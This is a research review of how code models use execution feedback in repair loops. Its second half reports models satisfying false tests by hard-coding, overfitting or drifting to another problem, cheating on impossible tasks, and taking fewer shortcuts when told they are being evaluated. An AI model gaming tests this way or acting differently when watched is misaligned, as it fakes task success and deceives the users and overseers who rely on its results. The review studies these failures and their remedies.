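In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) gave CodeGen-Mono, a 6.1-billion-parameter model, both correct and false feedback. They took MBPP problems for which 30 samples had produced no correct program, and paid people to explain what was wrong with one program for each. When the model attempted ten repairs with the right explanation, at least one was correct for 13.8% of the problems. When the explanations were shuffled between problems, this fell to 4.0%. The model was clearly using the explanations, but they contained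 much more information than test output does. For example, one person wrote that the program summed the three smallest numbers instead of the three smallest positive numbers, and that it should disregard negatives and zero.

They then trained a copy of the model on people's explanations and repairs, and the share of single repairs that worked rose from 2% to 19%. They did not repeat the shuffling test on this copy, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better use of the explanations. In the same study, InstructGPT, a stronger model, often wrote correct repairs even when its own explanation of the bug was wrong, so a correct program after feedback is poor evidence that the feedback led to it.

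Olausson, Inala and colleagues compared repair with independent sampling at equal numbers of programs in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023). On 300 problems from APPS, a collection of coding challenges, the result for GPT-4 depended on how the attempts were split between first programs and repairs. Ten first programs with one repair each solved 1.05 times as many problems as 20 independent programs. Two first programs with ten repairs each solved 0.97 times as many as 22 independent programs. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a larger set of first programs is more likely to include one close enough to correct to be worth repairing.

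They also found that diagnosing errors limited GPT-4 more than repairing them did. When GPT-4 explained its own errors, 33.3% of its repairs passed the tests, compared with 52.6% when human programmers explained them. An error message usually shows that something went wrong but not why, so the model has to work out the cause.

### A placebo-controlled study of small models

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) has the most detailed controls. The study used three untrained models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on problems from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to HumanEval and MBPP. Each of the 290 cases paired a model with a problem on which all eight of the model's earlier programs had failed the public tests. In each condition the model wrote four new programs, and a case counted as solved if any of them passed both the public and the hidden tests.

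| What the prompt added to the problem | Cases solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent resampling) | 26 (9.0%) |
| A notice that the solution had failed | 23 (7.9%) |
| Failing test results, without the program | 15 (5.2%) |
| Failed program and test results | 26 (9.0%) |
| Failed program and generic advice | 11 (3.8%) |
| Failed program alone | 8 (2.8%) |

All three conditions with a failed program also included the notice, which asked for "a corrected, different solution".

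The model solved fewer cases when shown its failed program alone than when it sampled again. It solved 25 cases only by resampling and 7 only when shown the program. The notice by itself made little difference, so the harm came from the program or from the longer prompt it required, which averaged 1,290 characters compared with 478 for the notice alone. Perhaps the old program leads the model to repeat the same mistakes.

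Adding the test results made up for this harm but did no better than resampling. Each method solved 20 cases that the other did not. The comparison with generic advice is the best evidence that the content mattered, since the program, the instruction and the number of bullet points were the same. In that comparison, 22 cases were solved with true results but not with generic advice, and 7 showed the reverse, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.004).

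Further tests gave little support for that finding. In a separate sample of 60 cases, generic advice did slightly better than true results. In a follow-up on 69 cases where an earlier program had passed at least a third of its public tests, true results solved only one more case than generic advice and six more than resampling, and neither difference was statistically significant. Single counts also vary a lot. Resampling, which is the same in every round, first solved 4, 4, 7 and 11 cases in the four rounds.

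İşcan tested only small models on problems they found very hard, so the results may not apply to larger or trained ones. But they suggest that training could help in a modest way, by teaching the model not to be held back by its own failed program.

### RLEF against independent attempts

Gehring and colleagues let each model write three programs per CodeContests problem, either independently or in a loop with feedback. The table compares the two methods for untrained models, models trained on single attempts, and models trained with RLEF.

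| Model and training | Validation, independent | Validation, in the loop | Test, independent | Test, in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 9.4% | 8.9% | 11.6% | 10.5% |
| 8B, single attempts | 10.3% | 10.2% | 9.9% | 10.9% |
| 8B, RLEF | 16.2% | 17.2% | 9.5% | 16.0% |
| 70B, untrained | 25.6% | 25.9% | 25.9% | 27.5% |
| 70B, single attempts | 28.3% | 31.1% | 27.3% | 32.9% |
| 70B, RLEF | 25.8% | 37.5% | 30.3% | 40.1% |

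For the larger model, the loop added 0.3 points on the validation problems and 1.6 on the test problems before training. After RLEF, it added 11.7 and 9.8. Training on single attempts also increased the gain from the loop, but by much less.

The smaller model's results are harder to interpret. On the test problems, RLEF improved its score only in the loop, which suggests it learned to repair programs. On the validation problems, its independent attempts improved almost as much as its score in the loop, which suggests it learned to write better programs. With 117 validation and 165 test problems, some of this difference could be chance, but either set alone would make the effect look more consistent than it is.

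The larger model's advantage in the loop carried over only partly to easier benchmarks. On HumanEval+, the model became better at writing programs and its scores rose by 5.4 points after RLEF, but the loop added 1.8 points both before and after. On MBPP+, the gain from the loop rose from 3.3 to 4.6 points. The smaller model gained more from the loop after RLEF than before on both benchmarks.

These comparisons may understate the benefit of resampling, because the models sampled at a temperature of 0.2. Temperature controls how random the output is, and at this low setting independently sampled programs tend to be alike. A model in the feedback loop gets a different prompt each turn, which can lead it to a different program even if it doesn't use the feedback.

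Gehring and colleagues also compared episodes of different lengths at a temperature of 1.0, which makes independent programs vary more. They gave each length the same total number of programs and allowed ten submissions per problem. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model mostly did best with independent programs. The larger model did better with three or five turns, although independent programs were competitive when the total was small. After RLEF, both models did better with multiple turns than with independent programs, and best with five turns. Ten turns brought no further gain.

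This is good evidence that the trained models do more than draw independent samples. But it doesn't show that they use the details of the feedback, because the loop also shows the model which programs have failed, and it can avoid writing them again.

The size of the edits suggests that avoiding repetition accounts for part of the gain. The researchers scored the similarity of successive programs by how many short character sequences they shared. Untrained models changed very little and often returned the same program, even when the feedback pointed to an error, while RLEF-trained models made larger changes. An untrained model that repeats itself wastes its remaining turns, so any training that made it write something different would help. A model that discarded the failed program and started again would also make large changes.

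### Random feedback

To test whether the details of the feedback matter, Gehring and colleagues gave the trained models feedback from a different problem. They chose that problem at random, ran an incorrect solution to it on its public tests, and showed the model the result. The episode still ended when the model's program passed the public tests for the problem it was solving, so the way programs were selected did not change.

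With random feedback, the models fixed far fewer errors after the first turn than with true feedback. The share of episodes that ended in a correct program (pass@1) was also lower, and the gap grew as the models had more turns. With true feedback, this share kept rising with the turn limit. These results would be hard to explain if the models only resampled, because the feedback would then make no difference.

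The chance that at least one of ten episodes succeeds (pass@10) fell only slightly. Gehring and colleagues take this to mean that, without useful feedback, the models resort to writing varied programs, some of which are correct. That is plausible, but pass@10 is also a poor measure of how much feedback helps. If each episode has a 40% chance of success with true feedback and a 30% chance with random feedback, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 99.4% with true feedback and 97.2% with random feedback. The 10-point difference for a single episode shrinks to about 2 points for ten.

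The drop in pass@1 may exaggerate the benefit of true feedback. RLEF's training always paired a failed program with its own test results, so a trained model probably relies on the feedback it is given. An error from another problem could lead it to change correct code. The experiment has no condition in which the trained model is told only that its program failed. Such a condition would show how much of the drop comes from losing information and how much from being misled.

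CodeContests statements usually include the public tests as examples, so the model has already seen the expected outputs. The feedback mostly adds facts about the program, such as what it printed, where it crashed or that it ran too long. A capable enough model could work out many of these facts by reading the code, so it would need the feedback less.

If the models use feedback, more of it should help. Gehring and colleagues tried this by running each program on 20 tests, including private ones, and reporting up to eight failures. The larger model's score rose from 37.5% to 40.4% on the validation problems and from 40.1%, the figure in their tables, to 41.2% on the test problems. The smaller model's score rose from 17.2% to 18.1% on the validation problems but fell from 16.0% to 14.4% on the test problems. The gains are small for so much extra information, especially since more thorough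 testing should also have made the choice of final program more reliable.

### Training without feedback

In another experiment, Gehring and colleagues removed the feedback during training. The 8-billion-parameter model always wrote three programs, and after each of the first two it received the message "Give it another try". It solved 10.9% of the test problems, compared with 16.0% for RLEF, and 12.2% of the validation problems, compared with 17.2%.

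The experiment also removed early stopping, so the difference of about five points doesn't directly measure the value of feedback. Under RLEF, an episode ends once a program passes the public tests, so the model can't replace a correct first program with a wrong one. Without early stopping, the model has to write two more programs and only the last one counts. In the example at the start of this section, that change alone would lower the score from 48.8% to 20%.

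Early stopping also affects what the model learns. When a passing program ends the episode, any of the three attempts can succeed, so the model benefits from trying something different after each failure. This benefit disappears when only the last program counts and the model gets no feedback on whether the earlier ones worked, because its best strategy is then to submit its best guess at a correct program. Some of the five points may therefore come from losing the incentive to vary attempts, and the experiment does not separate this effect from the loss of feedback.

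A better version would keep early stopping and remove only the test output. Getting another turn would still indicate to the model that its program had failed, because the episode ends when a program passes. If the model then scored close to 16.0%, the test output would add little beyond the fact that the program had failed.

### Simple and detailed feedback

van der Vleuten (2023), in *Dr. Boot*, comes close to that comparison with a much older and smaller model, CodeT5, which has 770 million parameters. Dr. Boot trains the model on its own correct programs, and on a reference solution when it fails. One version learned to repair after simple feedback without execution details. The other saw the error message, or the actual and expected outputs. The table shows MBPP scores for each version with both kinds of prompt, when the model always chose the most likely next token.

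| Training and prompt | First attempt | After one repair | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple training, simple prompt | 17.5% | 20.3% | 2.9 |
| Simple training, detailed prompt | 18.5% | 21.4% | 2.9 |
| Detailed training, simple prompt | 17.1% | 18.7% | 1.5 |
| Detailed training, detailed prompt | 18.4% | 19.9% | 1.5 |

Each version gained the same amount from a second attempt whether or not the prompt included execution details. The model trained on detailed feedback gained less, although scores varied by up to two points between training runs. One possible reason is that the MBPP prompt already contained the test, so the only new detail about a wrong answer was the program's output.

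Sampling more programs worked about as well as repair. With random sampling, the version trained on detailed feedback solved 18.1% of the problems when it wrote one program and repaired it if necessary, and 19.7% when it wrote two independent programs. It solved 34.8% with five programs and up to five repairs, and 35.7% with ten independent programs. On APPS the two approaches were almost equal, but this model solved fewer than 2% of those problems even with ten samples.

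Training on repairs improved first attempts on MBPP. The best first-attempt score in the table is 18.5%, compared with 15.9% for a model trained the same way without repairs. On APPS, training on repairs made first attempts worse. Van der Vleuten suggests that the longer APPS problems did not fit in the model's context together with the failed program. The MBPP result shows that repair training can be useful even if the model never learns to use the feedback.

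The μCode results also leave open whether models use the feedback or sample again. Jain and colleagues found that the untrained 8-billion-parameter model solved 52.1% of the MBPP problems with one attempt and 58.9% with up to three, while the 1-billion-parameter model rose from 36.5% to 38.9%. On HumanEval the gains were 0.6 and 1.3 points. Jain and colleagues take the better multi-turn scores as a sign that execution feedback is important. But the multi-turn models had up to three attempts and the single-turn models had one, so resampling could produce the same pattern.

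μCode's training makes this harder to settle, because the target program is the same after every failure on a problem. The larger model's gain on MBPP could come from better first programs. Scores for each turn would show when the improvement appears, though only a control with equal samples or altered feedback would show why.

### What changed code shows about agents

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of feedback use in coding agents, which decide for themselves when to run code. They studied two commercial agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, on 200 bugs from real software projects. When the agents could run code freely, they changed their code after a test run in 49.2% of cases (67.5% for Claude Code and 31.0% for Codex).

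These figures don't measure how often the test results were useful. A model that ignored every result and wrote a new program after each failure would have a rate of 100% on the problems it failed at first. An agent might also have planned the change before it ran the test. An agent that runs a test, sees it pass and rightly changes nothing has used the feedback but isn't counted.

Lin and colleagues also ran a more informative, controlled comparison. In one condition, they told the agents not to run tests and did not install the software that most tests needed. The table shows the share of bugs fixed with and without these restrictions on two versions of the SWE-bench benchmark.

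| Agent and benchmark | Running tests prohibited | No restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex, Lite | 74% | 73% |
| Codex, Verified | 73% | 75% |

The average difference was 1.25 points and was not statistically significant. Claude Code changed its code after a run in two thirds of cases, but being able to run code made little difference to how many bugs it fixed. One reason is that the agents chose their own tests, and a passing test gives an agent no reason to look for the remaining error. Claude Code failed to fix some bugs both with and without the restriction. Among the ones it tested after an edit, at least one test passed in 81% of cases. For Codex the figure was 100%.

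Execution may still help these agents. Each benchmark contributed only 100 bugs, and only one of the four comparisons was precise enough to rule out a difference of more than five points. Claude Code also ran a few tests despite being told not to. When the researchers blocked test commands on the Verified bugs, the agent fixed 63%, compared with 67% without restrictions.

Feedback can also crowd out other information. A third agent, OpenCode with the much weaker Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, did best when its instructions allowed roughly one test run, fixing 14% of the Lite bugs and 17% of the Verified bugs. With no limit on test runs, it fixed 6% and 14% and more often produced no patch. Lin and colleagues attribute this to test output filling the model's limited context.

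### How much of the gain is targeted repair?

RLEF's scores allow a rough estimate of how much of the improvement comes from writing better programs without feedback. On the validation and test problems combined, RLEF raised the larger model's score in the loop by 12.2 points and its score on independent attempts by 2.7. For the smaller model, the gains were 6.7 and 1.6 points. So nearly a quarter of the improvement also appears without the loop. The rest must come from more varied attempts, targeted repair or both, although the low sampling temperature may exaggerate that remainder. The estimate is also less reliable for the smaller model, because its results differed so much between the two sets of problems.

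Other methods divide the gain differently between the first attempt and later turns. With MURPHY's maximum rule, the OLMo-2 model improved by 8.3 points on its first HumanEval attempt but by only 6.2 after up to three attempts, so all of that gain could come from better first programs. COBALT's gain with Qwen3 on LiveCodeBench appeared mostly during the later turns. COBALT had no control with altered feedback, so that gain could come from more varied attempts as well as from repair.

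The random-feedback experiment is the best evidence that a trained model makes targeted repairs. It shows that RLEF-trained models respond to the details of the feedback, and that each episode is less likely to succeed when irrelevant feedback replaces the true feedback. It is still unknown how much of the gain from training depends on those details. More varied attempts probably account for a substantial share of the gain, since the untrained models often repeated themselves and the trained models, given ten episodes, solved nearly as many problems with random feedback as with true feedback.

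An experiment could separate the three sources of gain by starting from a fixed collection of failed programs. For each one, the model before training and the model after training would both write many new programs under three conditions. Let $p_0$ be the success rate when the prompt contains only the problem, $p_1$ the rate when it also contains the failed program and says that it failed, and $p_2$ the rate when it adds the true test results. Then

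$$p_2 = p_0 + (p_1 - p_0) + (p_2 - p_1).$$

The change in $p_0$ measures how much better the model has become at writing programs from the problem alone. The change in $p_1 - p_0$ measures whether it has learned to benefit from seeing the failed program, or at least to be hindered less by it. The change in $p_2 - p_1$ measures how much better it uses the details of the feedback to make repairs. Suppose the three rates are 10%, 6% and 8% before training and 14%, 15% and 22% afterwards. The 14-point gain in $p_2$ would then consist of 4 points from better programs, 5 from better handling of the failed program, and 5 from better use of the feedback details. Full episodes under the same conditions, all with early stopping, would show how these differences build up over several turns.

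Researchers could also test for targeted repair without giving the model false feedback. If a program fails two tests for different reasons, they could show the model one of the failures, chosen at random. A model that repairs the program would fix the failure it saw more often than the other, while a model that resamples would, on average, fix each equally often.

To find out whether training needs detailed feedback, researchers would have to train some models with full test results and others with only a message that the program failed, keeping the reward, the stopping rule and the number of attempts the same. COBALT would be a practical place to start, because researchers could remove the details from its recorded feedback and leave everything else unchanged. Each version would need several training runs.

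## What models do when the test results are wrong

A model that has learned to act on test results may also act on false ones. In RLEF's random-feedback test, the results came from a different problem, so the mismatch was fairly easy to notice. A wrong expected output for the right problem is harder to spot, and models can realistically make this mistake when they write the tests. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) found that coding agents struggle to write strong test suites from specifications. Seeing buggy code makes a model's tests worse, because the model may take the bug for intended behaviour. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), the number of misguided tests grew by about 32 over several rounds when the model saw the buggy code, and by 18 when it saw a written description instead.

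### Swapping the expected outputs

Chen and colleagues tested how models respond to such mistakes by altering problems from TACO-Dev, each of which has four public tests. They swapped the expected outputs of two public tests whose outputs differed, which made both tests wrong. This was possible for 184 of the 250 problems. The hidden tests, which determine the score, stayed correct. Each model wrote a program and then revised it eight times. Before each revision, it saw one public test that its latest program had failed.

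With four public tests, two are wrong, although Chen and colleagues describe the setting as having a few wrong tests among mostly correct ones. A correct program passes the two correct tests and fails the two altered ones, so all the feedback it receives is false, and the model's best response is to submit the same program again.

| Model | First program | After one revision | After eight revisions |
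|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | 30.2% | 25.5% | 25.0% |
| R1-Distill 8B, single attempts then COBALT | 40.3% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7% | 34.3% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, single attempts then COBALT | 47.0% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9% | 60.5% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5 | 82.4% | 71.4% | 78.1% |

All six models got worse, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. GPT-5's score alternated between about 71–75% and 78–80%. The model would change a correct program to satisfy a false test, fail a sound test as a result, and then change the program back. Claude's score mostly kept falling, although it rose from turn to turn on the unaltered problems.

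### Hard-coding, overfitting and drift

To see how the models went wrong, Chen and colleagues collected revisions made just after a model was shown that its program failed an altered, incorrect test. They included only revisions that passed that test and all the correct public tests. They sorted 50 of these by hand into three types, then had GPT-5 classify all the collected revisions. GPT-5's labels matched theirs on 47 of the 50.

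- **Hard-coding** adds a special case for the input in the false test. One problem asked for a function that recognizes prime numbers. The model's program already treated 2 as not prime because of one altered test. When the other altered test listed 0 as prime, the model added a line that returned true for 0.
- **Overfitted logic** adds a more general rule that fits the false test. In a problem about rearranging the numbers from 1 to *N*, a false test led the model to shift all the values so that the smallest was 1. This did no harm on valid inputs, where the smallest value is already 1, but the revision still counted.
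- **Semantic drift** means solving a different problem. In one task, a shopper can steal items only while the checkout assistant is busy with another item. Three items that took no time to process should have cost 111 in total, but the altered test expected 0. The next program let the shopper skip the checkout and pay nothing.

| Model | Hard-coding | Overfitted logic | Drift | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
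| R1-Distill 8B | 9 | 26 | 25 | 1 | 61 |
| After single attempts and COBALT | 40 | 70 | 82 | 4 | 196 |
| The same, with altered feedback in training | 23 | 45 | 45 | 6 | 119 |
| Qwen3 8B | 73 | 67 | 89 | 0 | 229 |
| After single attempts and COBALT | 435 | 171 | 249 | 0 | 855 |
| The same, with altered feedback in training | 15 | 6 | 64 | 0 | 85 |

Both totals more than tripled after training. Qwen3's errors rose from 1.0% to 3.6% of all revisions, with 16 episodes per problem and eight revisions per episode. Hard-coding accounts for just over half of the trained Qwen3 model's errors, although Chen and colleagues describe it as relatively rare. A reviewer could fairly easily notice a special case for one input, but drift is harder to catch because the program can look like an ordinary solution.

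The totals measure susceptibility imperfectly because a revision counts only if it also passes the sound public tests, and more capable models pass those more often. GPT-5 had more counted revisions than Claude (879 to 698) but finished with a much higher score. Its counted revisions came from only 30 problems, on which it often switched back and forth, while Claude's came from 57. Greater ability probably doesn't explain all of Qwen3's increase, though, because its total nearly quadrupled while its first-attempt score rose only from 38.7% to 47.0%.

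### Does turn-level reward cause this?

Training affected the scores less consistently than it affected the error counts. The table gives the change in score from the first program to the last, as a percentage of the first score.

| Training | R1-Distill 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | −17.3% | −10.3% |
| Single attempts | −2.9% | −6.3% |
| Single attempts, then COBALT | −12.5% | −11.8% |

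Chen and colleagues acknowledge that models trained with COBALT are more susceptible to incorrect feedback than the base models. The error counts support this, but R1-Distill lost a smaller share of its score to incorrect feedback after training than before. The comparison with single-attempt training is clearer, because adding COBALT worsened the decline for both models. Both stages reward programs for passing tests, but only COBALT trains the model on conversations that contain feedback, so the increased susceptibility seems to come from practice with feedback.

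A simple calculation shows why such practice could make a model too trusting. Suppose a share $q$ of the feedback is true. Following true feedback raises the expected reward by $g$, and following false feedback lowers it by $c$. If the model cannot tell the two apart, following all feedback pays when

$$q\,g > (1-q)\,c.$$

In ordinary COBALT training, $q$ is nearly 1, so the model gains nothing by checking an expected output against the problem statement. The same is true of RLEF, even though it uses a final reward. Turn-level reward is therefore probably not the specific cause, but we can't confirm this from the experiment because it includes no model trained on whole episodes with a final reward. Training one on the same problems with GRPO-MT and testing it with the same swapped outputs would provide that comparison.

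Reasoning training in general has a similar effect. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning on data that included mathematics and code. Two of its eight settings used LiveCodeBench problems with one false test. The model had three turns and saw the expected and actual output of every test. Submitting a program that passed all the tests, including the false one, counted as gaming the specification. Across the coding settings, the rate of gaming rose by an average of 301%. The researchers could not tell whether training had rewarded similar tricks or had changed how the models reason more generally. Before training, some models also struggled to get far enough in the harder tasks to game them.

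These results suggest that models can learn to satisfy false tests without a method like COBALT. They don't fit easily with the small declines that Chen and colleagues found after single-attempt training, though Chen and colleagues measured how many correct solutions the model lost, not how many programs passed a false test.

The risk is more direct when false tests also determine the reward. COBALT's hidden tests were sound, so its training did not reward a model for satisfying a false public test. *MURPHY* uses the same tests for feedback and reward. If one test in ten were false, a correct program would earn 0.9, while a program that also hard-coded the false answer would earn 1.0. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reached the reassuring conclusion in its title after deliberately corrupting test results in code training, but it corrupted only the rewards, whereas a false test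 in the feedback also shows the model which wrong answer to print.

### Sensitivity is not judgement

Models generally shouldn't ignore tests that seem to conflict with a problem statement, because examples often clarify what the statement leaves open. In *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) gave models vague requests such as "Remove duplicates from a list." In one version the example outputs kept the original order, and in the other they were sorted. Qwen3.8-27B wrote the right program for both versions in 65.8% of such pairs, compared with 11.1% for the older Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

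The newer model also lost more when the examples were wrong. On HumanEval+, replacing correct expected outputs with wrong ones lowered its score from 94.3% to 64.3%, and the older model's from 81.5% to 70.1%. Liang and colleagues caution that this association doesn't show that one response causes the other, and they tested single prompts without a repair loop. Still, a model can respond strongly to tests and be poor at recognizing when a test contradicts the request.

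The trained COBALT models distinguished true from false feedback to some extent. On the altered problems, Qwen3's next program passed the test in question 65.3% of the time after true feedback and 15.4% of the time after false feedback. Some of the difference may reflect judgement, but some false tests may also be hard to satisfy.

### Training on false feedback

To address this, Chen and colleagues included false feedback in training. They swapped expected outputs in 4,327 training problems, ran the latest program in each recorded history on the altered tests, and replaced the true feedback with the false result. The model did not have to generate any new histories. For Qwen3, this produced 6,894 extra examples, about a third of the enlarged training set. The hidden tests still determined the reward, so when the model followed a false test, this now tended to lower its reward.

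The error count fell from 855 to 85 for Qwen3 and from 196 to 119 for R1-Distill. On the altered problems, Qwen3's score rose from 47.7% to 50.5% by turn 8, whereas without this training it fell from 47.0% to 41.4%. R1-Distill's score rose at first from 42.5% but ended at 40.3%, which was still five points higher than without this training.

The price is less certain. Qwen3's final LiveCodeBench score dropped from 38.0% to 37.4%, which could easily be chance, while R1-Distill's rose from 31.2% to 32.3%. Both models also improved slightly on the unaltered TACO-Dev problems. The clearest sign of a cost is how often Qwen3 passed the test it had just seen:

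| Feedback and problems | COBALT | With altered feedback in training |
|---|---|---|
| True feedback, all altered problems | 65.3% | 51.5% |
| False feedback, all altered problems | 15.4% | 2.1% |
| True feedback, easier subset | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| False feedback, easier subset | 13.5% | 1.6% |

On the easier subset of problems, where at least a quarter of the sampled episodes included a correct program, the model became more resistant to false feedback with almost no downside. On harder problems, it is less able to work out the right answer, and so less able to judge whether the expected output is wrong. Chen and colleagues read 50 episodes in which the model had not followed true feedback. Usually it had tried to follow the feedback and failed, but in nine episodes its reasoning contained mistaken doubts about the feedback.

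The experiment used the same kind of swap in training and testing, so it doesn't show whether the model would resist other mistakes, such as a test based on a misread requirement. The remedy also gave Qwen3 about 50% more training examples. A control with the same number of extra unaltered examples would show how much of the improvement came from the false feedback.

### Instructions and a way out

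A model that can only submit another program cannot directly report a bad test. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents coding tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so any program that passed had to violate it. GPT-5 passed 92% of one set of these tasks under a loose instruction, but only 1% when told to stop and explain any flawed test. On tasks from real software projects, letting agents submit repeatedly with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. An option to call for human help lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

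Developers have reported similar behaviour in their own models. Anthropic noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes special-cased tests, typically after several failed attempts at a general solution. A later Anthropic system card, quoted by Taucher (2025), defines special-casing as writing insufficiently general solutions to pass tests. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that Anthropic attributed the behaviour partly to reinforcement learning that had rewarded it.

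Newer models cheat less, but they still cheat. According to *Section 4a*, a digest of an Anthropic system card from 2026, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when told not to. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. In quick, tentative tests described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in about 10% of runs on a broader benchmark, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But on a coding task with a flawed grader, Fable 5.2 tailored its solution to the evaluation data. In another environment, telling it that the task measured agent behaviour cut its rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%. Low rates in obvious tests may therefore understate how often the model takes shortcuts elsewhere.

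### Better tests and discarded edits

Another approach is to improve the tests. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) compared generated tests from different sources in otherwise identical repair loops. Tests written from the individual rules of a specification worked better than tests written from a short request, even when the number of request-based tests was doubled.

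*Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) guards against wrong generated tests by checking each edit and discarding those that don't help, partly to avoid changes that pass one test but fail others. This can catch drift, because a program that solves a different problem will usually fail some of the other tests. It is less likely to catch hard-coding. In Chen and colleagues' altered problems, for example, a correct program passes two of the four public tests, and hard-coding one false answer raises that to three without breaking anything else.
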